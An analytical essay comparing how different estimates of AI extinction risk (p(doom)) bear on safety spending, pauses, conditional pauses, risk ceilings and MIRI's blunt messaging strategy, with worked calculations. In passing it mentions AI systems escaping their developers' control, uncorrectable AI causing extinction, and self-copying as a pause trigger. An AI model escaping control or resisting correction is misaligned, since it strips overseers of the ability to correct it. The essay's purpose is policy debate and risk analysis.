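The only benefit of AI considered so far is wealth, which matters less to people as they get richer, but AI might also cure diseases. Jones considers a one-off risk of extinction in a version where successful AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. At θ = 2, this raises the tolerable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does, and they can be compared directly with the years that extinction would take away.

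*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. It counts only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will die without some enormous medical advance. Someone with 40 years left, who could live for 1,400 if superintelligence went well, would gain expected years of life from any gamble with a risk of death below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The paper's simplest model gives a similar limit. That model ignores how the gains are distributed and the possibility that the thousandth year of life is worth less than the fiftieth, but the more detailed models still often favour accepting a high risk.

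For many settings, Bostrom's abstract recommends advancing quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduces the abstract.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and thinks AI might kill him before he is 65, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote it as vague support for going faster, even though its calculations assume away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper examines one element of ethics that might have a place in a fuller view. According to the note that opens the LessWrong version, Bostrom had planned to cover the impersonal case too but left it out for length.

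The disagreement with Growiec and Prettner is mainly about whose losses count. They acknowledge that AI might reduce other dangers, but argue that the background risk of human extinction is tiny compared with the risk from AI. That may be right, but the comparison leaves out each person's own risk of dying from other causes, such as heart disease. Jones admits that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people think extinction is worse. Anyone who also cares about people not yet born has much more to lose from extinction than someone who cares only about people alive today.

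A model can also justify a sizeable risk without assuming that AI would give people very long lives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent come out surprisingly easily as a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept even higher risks. The post concludes that safety techniques might not reduce the total risk, because they could persuade such actors to deploy systems they would otherwise have found too dangerous.

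### How much to pay for safety

Growiec and Prettner calculate the most a planner would pay to make AI safe when the planner cannot stop others from building it. With risk aversion (θ) at 1, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption, every year, for ever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At higher levels of risk aversion, the planner would give up nearly everything.

The 87.5% figure follows from logarithmic utility. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the average utility in the successful world is about 20.8, so a 10% chance of losing it lowers expected utility by 2.08. The planner would therefore accept a drop in ln *C* of up to 2.08, which means dividing consumption by eight, an 87.5% cut. At 30% annual growth, consumption would recover to its original level in about seven years, so the sacrifice is less austere than it sounds. Even one eighth of this society's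 wealth would soon be more than anyone has today.

The same reasoning gives the price of avoiding any other risk *p*, as a share of consumption:

1 − e^(−20.8*p*).

That is 19% for a risk of 1%, 34% for 2%, 87.5% for 10% and more than 99.99% for 60%. A planner facing a 60% risk would give up only about three times as much as one facing a 2% risk, because the share given up can't exceed 100%.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity spends far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate of $50 million for work on catastrophic AI risks in 2020. They are probably right, but they overstate their case when they claim that even the very low p(doom) of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic, would justify spending at least 10% of consumption. They get that figure by assuming that an AI takeover happens. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, a takeover is very unlikely and the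 total risk is about 0.01%, which would justify the planner spending well under 1% of consumption.

These prices are also for complete safety, which nobody can guarantee. A model of spending should include how much the spending reduces the risk, as Jones (2025) does in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Jones counts only the lives of people who already exist.

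In his baseline, the risk of extinction is 1%, and it arrives all at once after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it, with diminishing returns after that. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output on safety in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best share is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%.

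On Jones's other assumptions, a society should spend nothing if the risk is below about 0.24%, because even the first dollar buys too little safety. Above that threshold, spending rises steeply at first and then more slowly. Extending his equation beyond the risks he considers gives about 56% of output for a risk of 60%, which is less than two and a half times the share for a risk of 2%. The rise slows because the returns to spending diminish, as they do in the logarithmic curve for individual effort, and because each extra dollar is a greater sacrifice as consumption shrinks.

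Jones has no data on how much spending would reduce the risk, so he ran ten million simulations, drawing the initial risk at random from between 0% and 2% and varying how much of it society could remove, at what cost, and over how long. The best share of output to spend on safety averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs but zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, but the best share was still zero in 13% of runs, so even a society that takes the risk seriously needs to know whether spending would reduce it enough to be worthwhile.

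Counting future people would raise these figures. Adding one future generation the size of the present one lifts the baseline share from 15.8% to 29.5%. But Shulman and Thornley think governments should stay with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on giving full weight to everyone who might ever live, because that would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

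### How expecting extinction can weaken the case for prevention

In all of these models, a higher risk of extinction is a reason to give up more to reduce it. But someone who expects the world to end soon also has less reason to invest in anything whose benefits come slowly. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that this applies even to preventing extinction.

The model discounts future consumption only because people may not be alive to benefit from it. Each year, a person dies with probability *m*, and humanity goes extinct with probability *M*. Someone who cares only about their own consumption multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), the chance that they will be alive to enjoy it. If births replace deaths, someone who cares equally about their descendants multiplies it by only 1 − *M*, because some of their family will be alive to benefit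 unless humanity goes extinct.

When people learn that extinction is more likely than they thought, they become less willing to make long-term investments, possibly including investments in reducing that risk. For example, if a research programme will pay off in 30 years, people who think the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1% would expect a 97% chance that anyone will be around to benefit. People who think the yearly risk is 3% would expect a 40% chance, so the programme would be worth less than half as much to them.

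Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. People who believe that a particular measure would lower the risk can approve it and lower their estimate of *M* at the same time, which makes them more patient again. They give the example of a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities. On this view, a campaigner who convinces people that disaster is likely, but not that any measure would reduce the risk, could make them less willing to act.

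The argument is purely theoretical and much stronger for slow measures than for quick ones. A person who expects superintelligence in five years has little reason to fund a thirty-year programme but good reason to support a law that could pass this year. Soares has stopped saving for retirement, as the model predicts, but he works full time on preventing extinction. The paper also offers this impatience as an explanation for why humanity spends so little on preventing catastrophes. But it describes politicians as behaving as though *M* were about zero, and people who ignore the risk can't be impatient because of it.

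Thorstad's objection to reducing existential risk in a very dangerous world rests on the same fact, that a future under constant threat is probably short. Let *r* be the risk of extinction in every century, and let *v* be the value of each century that humanity survives. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next one as well with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

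*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Now suppose that an act cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and does nothing about later centuries. The chance of surviving this century goes up by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, and these add up to *v*/*r*. The act is worth

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

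In this model, the value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Removing a tenth of it is worth a tenth of a century's value whether the risk is 1% or 90%, and removing all of it is worth one century's value.

An act that removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point eliminates a fraction 0.01/*r* of the risk, so it is worth 0.01*v*/*r*. That is *v* for someone who puts the risk at 1%, and 0.05*v* for someone who puts it at 20%.

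### One dangerous transition or many

The usual reply to Thorstad is the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk is *r* this century and falls to a much lower *q* in every later one, surviving this century is worth *v*/*q*, where *v* is the value of one century. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then worth *frv*/*q*, which is proportional to *r*. If *q* is 0.1%, removing 1% of this century's risk is worth 2*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.1*v* when it is 1%. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth 10*v* in either case.

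The reply depends on the danger passing quickly. If the perils last for twenty centuries before the risk falls to 0.1%, the 1% reduction is worth about 0.04*v* at a risk of 20% and 0.08*v* at a risk of 1%. At a risk of 20%, humanity is very unlikely to survive long enough to reach safety, so most of the value of reaching it is lost.

Leopold Aschenbrenner has modelled one reason why risk might fall. In his model, consumption raises the risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, they value their lives more and spend more on protecting them, so the risk first rises and then falls. Jones notes that in later work with Philip Trammell, Aschenbrenner found that it may be best to speed up growth to get through the dangerous period sooner. Someone who believes in the time of perils therefore needn't favour slowing AI down.

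Superintelligence might bring a short period of peril for a different reason. Bostrom calls a danger a *step risk* if it comes from moving between situations rather than from remaining in one. If people build superintelligence once, and the resulting system has goals that include human survival and helps protect them from other dangers, they face one great danger followed by relative safety, and the linear relationship holds again.

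But the danger may continue after the transition. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, an AI system that starts with good goals can still cause extinction decades later if people can't correct it. Growiec and Prettner also consider a risk that keeps rising as the AI-run economy grows. Their baseline planner then rejects transformative AI unless the risk rises extremely slowly, because people who are already rich gain too little from extra consumption to justify the risk.

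The answer also depends on what the advocate is trying to achieve. Someone who wants a safe transition can reasonably hope that it will only have to succeed once. A permanent ban on superintelligence would have to hold in every decade, probably while the necessary computers got cheaper, so each year of success would still leave the future at risk. Thorstad's model fits a ban better, unless the time gained makes a later transition safer. None of this matters much to people who care only about those alive today, because those people won't live to see later centuries.

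### From a society to one person

Agreeing that the United States should spend 15.8% of its output on AI safety wouldn't imply that each American should give 15.8% of their income. At Jones's baseline, the first dollar spent buys roughly three dollars' worth of safety, but that benefit is shared among about 340 million people, so the person who paid gets about a millionth of a cent. A selfish citizen should therefore vote for the programme but give it nothing voluntarily. An altruist would count the whole three dollars, compare that with the good a dollar could do elsewhere, and perhaps give much more than 15.8% because the government was giving so little.

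The planner also has powers that campaigners lack. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the real decision about transformative AI will be made by a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who seem to have exceptionally little aversion to existential risk and may feel that competition forces them to gamble. The planner's threshold shows where a policy should change, but not whether a phone call, a donation or a resignation would change the minds of the people in charge.

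Jones's baseline programme lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which would save about 1.1 million American lives in expectation, before counting its cost. Whatever their views on p(doom), people differ in how much they can raise the chance of such a programme. A former aide to the relevant committee might raise it by one in a million with a year of campaigning, which would save about one life in expectation. Someone who knows nobody in politics might raise it by one in a billion, which would save about a thousandth of a life.

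## A pause at a credence of 1 to 5%

Jones's safety programme would let AI companies keep developing their systems while society paid for research. Many campaigners instead want a *pause*, meaning a halt or slowdown in developing the most capable systems. Lukas Gloor (2024), in *AI pause can be the best course of action*, disagrees with critics who often say that such an extreme measure makes sense only for someone who is very confident of disaster. He thinks a pause would "clearly be good" if there were a robust argument that pausing for five years would cut the risk of ruin from 5% to 4%, even though some people would die preventable deaths in the meantime.

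Gloor complains that people argue too much about how high the baseline risk is and too little about whether a pause would reduce it. He considers it a mistake to think a pause can only make sense when the risk is above 50%.

### What people with low credences ask for

Gloor himself puts the risk at 70% and assumes the 5% for the sake of argument. People who actually have low credences tend to ask for less than a pause.

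Liam Robins, a blogger in Washington, published *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* in 2025. He listed claims that would each mean humanity was spared if true, such as that human-level AI isn't coming soon, and multiplied the chances that they were false to get about 37.5%. He then lowered the figure to 2.76%, because superforecasters, AI developers and the long history of failed doomsday predictions all suggested that humanity would be fine. At that credence, he wanted more safety work, regulation that disrupted the industry as little as possible, and continued AI innovation.

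He argued mainly from the size of the stakes. He valued humanity's survival at at least $1 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-thousand risk would justify spending $1 trillion to fight it. Like Growiec and Prettner's prices, the $1 trillion is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending that much might remove only a small part of it.

A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) dropped most of the discount, which he now considered a mistake. His credence had risen about sixfold (or about fivefold from the 3.38% he now gives as the earlier figure), mainly because he had changed his method. He still asked only for "serious attention" from policymakers, industry leaders and the public. One would expect his request to change this little if his credence was well above the threshold for what he was asking.

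Another blogger reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He thinks the world should do much more to prevent this and encourages readers to take jobs in alignment. He has also written that society is clearly doing too little, whether a person puts the risk at 1% or 60%. But he objects to the idea that banning AI is the only thing worth trying, and favours pursuing many measures at once, some of which would slow AI down.

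His 2.6% comes from multiplying five probabilities:

- a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents
- a 30% chance that these don't turn out aligned by default
- a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods then fail to align them
- a 40% chance that people don't shut AI down after a near miss
- an 80% chance that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone.

The 2.6% estimate therefore assumes that people would probably stop AI development if it nearly went wrong. Without that assumption, the estimate would be 6.5%. Anyone deciding whether to campaign for a shutdown should start from a figure closer to 6.5%, unless they expect the shutdown to happen without campaigning. The reviewer separately puts the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%, so he is less optimistic than the 2.6% suggests.

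*My AI vibes are shifting* describes a drop in credence from roughly 5% to roughly 1%. It still presents AI as probably a very serious issue to focus on and understand, but not necessarily one that calls for a slowdown in the next two years.

These positions are consistent with one another. Safety research costs money but causes little delay, so it can be worth supporting at a very low credence. A pause would also delay whatever good AI would do, so justifying one requires a higher credence or a larger reduction in risk. When people cite low-credence authors in support of a pause, they are usually citing arguments for measures with much smaller downsides, such as safety research.

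### Risk limits in other industries

Some supporters of PauseAI, a group that protests for a halt, argue that a 1% chance of death from AI is enough to justify one, because nobody would accept that risk as a side effect of any other industry.

Official standards for nuclear power support them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial risks, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances. Robins's original estimate of 2.76% over 15 years is about 1 in 540 a year, nearly 19 times that limit. The regulator also treats a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

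The British limit is for annual risk, so one can apply it to a 1% credence only if the time span is given. A 1% risk spread evenly over a century is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is right at the limit, while a 1% risk over the next decade is ten times the limit.

American and European aviation authorities are stricter still, and expect any single failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of around one in a billion per hour of flight.

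Surgeons routinely perform heart operations that kill 1% or more of their patients, but those patients have agreed to the operation and most would do worse without it. No regulator would license a vaccine for healthy children that carried the same risk. Neither Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery nor the comparison with a power station settles the matter, because each relies on something true. The first relies on the fact that everyone alive will die of something, and the second on the fact that almost nobody has agreed to the risk.

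A critic of the PauseAI argument objected that industrial limits are based on statistics, while the 1% for AI is somebody's guess. This is only partly right, because regulators also act on estimates of the chance of reactor accidents that have never happened. Engineers make these estimates by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. However, the steps in an argument for AI catastrophe lack the long service records that pumps and valves have.

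The standards also don't address Gloor's concern, because they can show that a risk is too high but not whether a particular measure would reduce it. Closing a reactor makes that reactor much less dangerous, but if one country's regulator halts AI development, the danger may move to another country.

### What a pause would have to achieve

The calculation below is an illustration and isn't taken from any author discussed here. It starts with only the people alive today, about 8.2 billion. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence that went well would end all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would result in at most 62 million more deaths.

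Suppose also that the pause halves the risk of extinction. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, that is a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, which saves 205 million lives in expectation. A one-year pause is then clearly worthwhile. If halving the risk takes five years, the delay leads to up to 310 million deaths, and the pause isn't worthwhile.

Since 62 million is about 0.76% of 8.2 billion, the threshold credence is

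0.76% × (years of delay) ÷ (fraction of the risk removed).

| Length of pause | Removes half of the risk | Removes a fifth | Removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.5% | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| Five years | 7.6% | 19% | 38% |

The person at 2% should therefore support only the one-year pause that halves the risk, while the person at 60% should support every pause in the table.

Gloor's example is a five-year pause that removes a fifth of the risk, so its threshold is 19%, nearly four times the 5% credence he assumes. At 5%, the pause would save 82 million lives in expectation and lose up to 310 million, so it is a bad idea if only present lives count and AI really would end death. At his own credence of 70%, it would save more than a billion lives and easily be worth it.

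His example can still work if AI would do less for people's health. If superintelligence would eventually prevent fewer than about a quarter of deaths, a five-year pause would result in fewer than 82 million additional deaths. Slower arrival of the cures wouldn't be enough, because a pause delays every stage by the same five years. Counting years of life instead of lives would help, provided that AI would cure some diseases without ending ageing, because the people who die in any given year are mostly old, while extinction would kill children too.

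Counting future generations changes the result more. If people count ten generations of the present size, including this one, extinction becomes ten times as bad while the harm from delay stays the same. The thresholds for a pause that halves the risk fall to 0.15% if it lasts one year and 0.76% if it lasts five. The pause in Gloor's example then saves the equivalent of 820 million lives, which easily outweighs the harm from delay. Bostrom notes that he counted future people in his 2003 work and found that even very long delays could be best if they lowered existential risk.

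However, anyone who counts future people must also give more weight to the ways a pause could raise the risk. If a pause lets a less careful country take the lead, and this adds one percentage point of risk, the harm is also ten times as great.

A pause that removes none of the risk has no threshold in this calculation, because it leads to deaths and prevents none. It would still postpone the disaster, which matters a lot to someone who is nearly certain of one but very little to someone whose credence is 2%. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains how a pause could even increase the risk. In Gan's model, a pause stops the step risk described earlier but not the *state hazard*, which is the danger from systems already in use. If safety research achieves nothing during the pause, people later face the same steps after extra months of exposure to the existing systems.

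If safety research is productive, the losses from a delay can be smaller than they seem. In Gan's scenario, a company's computing power doubles every six months. A company that starts a year late can follow its original research path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can spend much of the rest on safety. This plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity for which it is guaranteed to work. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these results are weak evidence of what a pause would do about a risk of 2%. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

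### How long to wait

A planner could also end the pause once further waiting is no longer worth it. Bostrom calculates the best waiting time for various risks and rates of safety progress. In his basic model, with a risk of 5%, it is best to launch superintelligence at once if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, and to wait 6.8 months if it cuts the risk by 50% a year. With a risk of 1%, it is best to launch at once even if the risk falls by 90% a year.

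This model is biased against short pauses because it assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which gives the average person 40 years left. The world's population is fairly young, so the real figure is about one in 130. With the real death rate and a risk that halves every year, the best wait at 5% is about 2.2 years instead of 6.8 months. At 1%, it is still best not to wait.

The planner should wait until the remaining risk has fallen to about 1.1%, where another month of safety work saves no more people than die in a month. Every doubling of the initial risk therefore adds one year to the pause. By the recalculated waiting times, the best pause is about eleven months at a credence of 2%, 2.2 years at 5% and 5.8 years at 60%. This is the logarithmic curve described earlier for individual effort. Someone at 60% has thirty times the credence of someone at 2% but should want a pause only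 six to seven times as long.

### What a false alarm costs

A reader of Gloor's post raised a separate objection about timing. The reader imagined a huge campaign to stop the release of GPT-5 on the grounds that it might lead to extinction. The campaign fails and nothing terrible happens, and the same is true of GPT-6 and GPT-7. By the time a really dangerous system appears, people ridicule the idea of a pause. This reader thought 5% was far too high, but said that even at 5% they would wait to call for a pause until there was a significant chance of imminent danger. Gloor agreed that timing was an important part of the discussion.

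A critic of PauseAI made a similar point about people who put the risk at 1%. By their own estimate there is a 99% chance that no disaster comes, and in that case alarmist slogans would damage the reputation of everyone who worries about AI. If the danger arrives later than the protesters expect, the lost credibility could increase the risk. The protesters' side replied that they would gladly look foolish if everyone survived, but this doesn't address the critic's worry that people may not listen to the next warning.

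A simple rule captures the trade-off. Let *B* be the benefit of a warning that turns out to be justified, and *K* the cost of one that turns out to be false. If *p* is the probability that the warning is justified, a person should give it when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*, which means when

*p* > *K*/(*B* + *K*).

Someone at 2% should warn if the good a justified warning does (*B*) is more than 49 times the harm a false one does (*K*). The ratio is 19 for someone at 5% and only two thirds for someone at 60%. *B* depends on the value of humanity's survival and on the chance that anybody acts on the warning and that the action works. If success were certain and *K* were a few people's reputations, 2% would probably be enough. If the chance of success is only one in a million, a justified warning is worth a millionth of humanity's survival, and *K* may no longer be small by comparison.

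The *p* in this rule may also be much lower than the person's p(doom). Someone might put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and the chance of extinction from the next model at 0.01%. A campaign against the next model should use the second figure, because people will judge the campaign by what that model does. A campaign that presents the danger as growing over several generations of AI can use a higher figure.

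Weather forecasters have worried about false alarms for decades, but the evidence that false alarms do harm is mixed. About three quarters of American tornado warnings have been false alarms. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where more of the earlier warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12 to 29% more deaths. In 2019, Lim, Liu and Egnoto found, from surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether residents took shelter. Residents believed the warnings were more accurate than they were.

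Repeated false alarms may make people less careful, but they don't seem to make warnings useless. The comparison with AI is loose, because people in the southeastern United States know that tornadoes exist and see the damage every year. Nobody has seen AI cause an extinction, so a sceptical audience has less reason to forgive a mistake.

There has been one rough test, with AI itself, of the view that one ignored warning ruins all later ones. In March 2023, an open letter asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The companies carried on, and no catastrophe followed. Yet people still took the idea of slowing down seriously. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed the July 2026 call for a coordinated slowdown by the time Robins wrote about it. AI had become far more capable by then and had caused some alarming incidents, so support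 might have grown even faster without the earlier letter, but the outcome still counts against that view.

Bostrom lists many ways that campaigns for a pause could backfire. For example, failed warnings could be discredited, or a pause could come so early that people find it pointless and refuse to repeat it. But he also notes that a failed campaign could help if governments and companies pay for more safety work as a more acceptable alternative to pausing.

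### Waiting for a clearer sign

The advice to save the alarm for later assumes that a clear sign of danger will come while there is still time to act. Suppose, for illustration, that the disaster will come with one of the next five generations of AI, each equally likely, and that every false alarm loses a quarter of the remaining audience. A campaigner who warns before every generation will have, on average, 61% of the original audience left when the warning matters. A campaigner who waits for a clear sign will have the whole audience, but will warn them only if the sign comes. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of a timely sign is above 61%. If each false alarm loses just a tenth of the remaining audience, the chance has to be above 82%.

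Robins thinks such signs have already come. He points to several recent incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control without causing a catastrophe, and to the flurry of interest from companies and officials that followed. He thinks these incidents disproved the fear that AI would jump straight from harmless to lethal. That goes too far, since small incidents now don't guarantee larger ones before a fatal one. Even he puts the chance that people would identify a misaligned system and stop it from taking over at only 30%, up from 20% a year earlier.

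A successful warning can also look like a false alarm, because if a pause prevents a disaster, the public sees the losses from the pause and no disaster. PauseAI's supporters make this fair point in reply to worries about their reputation, but it also means that everyone else has no way to tell a campaign that prevented a disaster from one that was wrong about the danger.

### Pauses that depend on evidence

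Campaigners can avoid part of the problem by asking for a *conditional pause*, which begins only if AI systems cross an agreed line. For example, a law might require a company to stop making its systems more capable once they can copy themselves to other computers and keep running without human help. The company could resume once it showed that doing so wasn't dangerous. If no system crosses the line, the law does little harm and nobody has raised a false alarm.

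A law that pauses AI development only once a set line is crossed suits people with low credences particularly well, since they expect the line to be crossed late or never. Someone at 2% and someone at 60% can support the same law while disagreeing about whether it will ever take effect. A later pause may also do more good, because researchers would have more capable systems to study. *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the pause debate, describes a related idea called the "surgical pause". The leading companies would keep their lead over competitors until safety work is most useful, which probably isn't now, and then use that lead to pause and do the work. A single leading company could do this alone, although agreements with other companies or governments would give it more time.

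Bostrom also finds that letting the launch date depend on test results works better than fixing it in advance. In one of his models, a planner starts out treating seven levels of initial risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and learns from tests as safety work proceeds. Testing improved the expected result in all eight scenarios he tried, though by less than 4%. When the real risk was 1%, the planner still waited between four months and a year and a half in most scenarios, because it took time to learn that the system was fairly safe. A planner who had known the risk from the start would have launched at once. Uncertainty can therefore justify a short pause even when the true risk is low. But the planner's initial estimates average 50%, so somebody whose credence is 2% would have less reason to wait.

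A conditional pause works only if tests catch dangerous abilities in time and officials act on the results. It is also harder to explain to the public than "pause AI", and companies have more opportunities to get around a complicated rule than a simple one.

The condition can also be reversed, so that development is forbidden until somebody proves that it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses how governments should respond if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%, and proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. The proposal builds on a public statement calling for a ban that would end only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly backs the idea. When the evidence is unclear, a conditional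 pause lets development continue, while this treaty keeps it stopped. Since the evidence may stay unclear for a long time, the choice between them matters a great deal to someone with a credence of 2%, who would expect the treaty to delay a technology that was probably safe.

The *risk ceiling* that Gan analyses is a conditional rule based directly on the probability of disaster. The AI Futures Project proposes that no company should be allowed to run an existential risk above a set level, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. A company that reached the ceiling would have to slow down just enough to stay below it and move the freed computing power into safety research.

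Suppose that the most dangerous period of AI development lasts 18 months, as the AI Futures Project estimates, and that the risk is spread evenly over it. An assessor who puts the total risk at 2% would calculate about 0.1% a month and let the company carry on. One who puts it at 60% would calculate about 5% a month and order it to slow down. Whether the company had to slow down would then depend on which assessor the government chose.

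## Blunt warning from near-certainty: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky would want the strictest assessor available. They think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, so their main hope is that nobody builds it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on alignment for most of its history. In January 2024 it announced that this research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would now prioritise policy work and communication. The change makes sense given MIRI's premises. Someone who thinks alignment research can't finish in time has to hope that governments will stop the AI companies, and governments seldom do anything that drastic unless many voters and officials understand the reason.

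Soares also had a more hopeful motive. He began meeting political staff in the summer of 2023, and they took the danger seriously enough that he told Yudkowsky the world was ready for a book. They started writing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in early 2024, and it came out in September 2025. The title states the argument without giving a probability. Soares was open about using the book as a campaign tool. Advance orders would put it on the best-seller lists and bring it national attention, and politicians might then discuss in public what some of them already told him in private.

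### What Soares means by courage

Three months before publication, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urged others to be equally frank. He thinks listeners will treat the belief that AI may kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and serious. He also thinks speakers can claim authority, because Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers have all said there is a real problem.

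Soares's main complaint is about people who fear extinction but talk to officials about something milder. He describes a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest remark anyone made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that he feared superintelligence would wipe out humanity, starting perhaps within three years. Soares considers the milder talk useless at best, because it draws attention away from the main problem, and harmful at worst, because listeners can tell that the speaker is holding something back. The courage he calls for concerns what people say, and he accepts that an arrogant or overconfident tone can annoy listeners and cause a backlash.

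One dinner is weak evidence, and some people told Soares that officials were probably just saying what their supporters wanted to hear, so he relied mostly on the advance praise for the book. He and Yudkowsky had approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also reached people through distant personal connections, such as a friend whose childhood friend was the son of a well-connected economist. Almost all of these people thought the issue was at least important, and most endorsed the book.

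Soares is fairly candid about how he selected this evidence. Famous people who received unsolicited emails rarely answered. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private wouldn't do so in public. He and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of their attempts but gave up, so nobody can calculate an overall success rate. Even if the seven security professionals had been a random sample, five successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 29% and 96%.

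The endorsements also support a narrower claim than the one Soares draws from them. A reader can call a subject important without thinking that extinction is likely, and somebody at 2% could honestly write such a blurb. Soares replied to doubts about selection by saying that the praise would have surprised him even if he had picked only the best of it. That is a reasonable point. It shows that some respected people will publicly support a very blunt book, which many campaigners had doubted, but it leaves open how many such people there are. (The essay also asks its readers to order the book, so its author had a reason to sound encouraging.)

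### The dispute over SB 1047

The essay's chief example of timidity is SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Soares, who was friends with some of the people who helped draft it, had advised making it much more explicit about extinction, with stronger rules to match. One of these friends thought the veto proved him wrong, because the bill was already slightly too controversial and a weaker version might have become law.

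Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would set the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said that it would protect established companies from new competitors. Both men were talking about AI as an ordinary young industry. To Soares this meant that they hadn't heard the warning at all, and he thought the bill was partly to blame, since people who expect everyone to die don't usually respond by requesting annual safety reports. (His description undersells the bill, which also required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down.)

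He admits that each of them read the same events as support for what they already believed. The friend was later surprised by the book's endorsements, but still wasn't sure a bolder SB 1047 would have done better, because frankness that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

A commenter on the essay asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it certainly wouldn't have. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, aimed openly at extinction. As far as he could remember, he had said at the time that this would make the bill less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation. So he and his friend disagreed partly because his friend cared mostly about getting a law, while Soares cared mostly about what people would be willing to discuss afterwards.

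By the first standard, the friend has the stronger argument. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same state senator. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Soares could reply that such a law does almost nothing to prevent extinction.

Their credences may explain some of this. Suppose a modest law multiplies the odds of survival by 1.1. For someone who puts extinction at 25%, the law raises the chance of survival by 1.7 percentage points, which is enough to justify a good deal of compromise. For someone who puts it at 95%, the law adds less than half a point, and its effect on later debates may easily matter more than that gain.

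### The advice at 10% or 25%

Soares thinks the difference between a 25% and a 90% chance of extinction should hardly affect what a person tells an official. He worries that people who argue about these figures among themselves come to think of themselves as uncertain, and then convey only that uncertainty when an official asks how bad things look. Yet nearly all of them agree that companies are recklessly trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and he would have them say that first. One commenter doubted that people often convey only their uncertainty, and another guessed that people hedge mainly because they fear their position is unpalatable.

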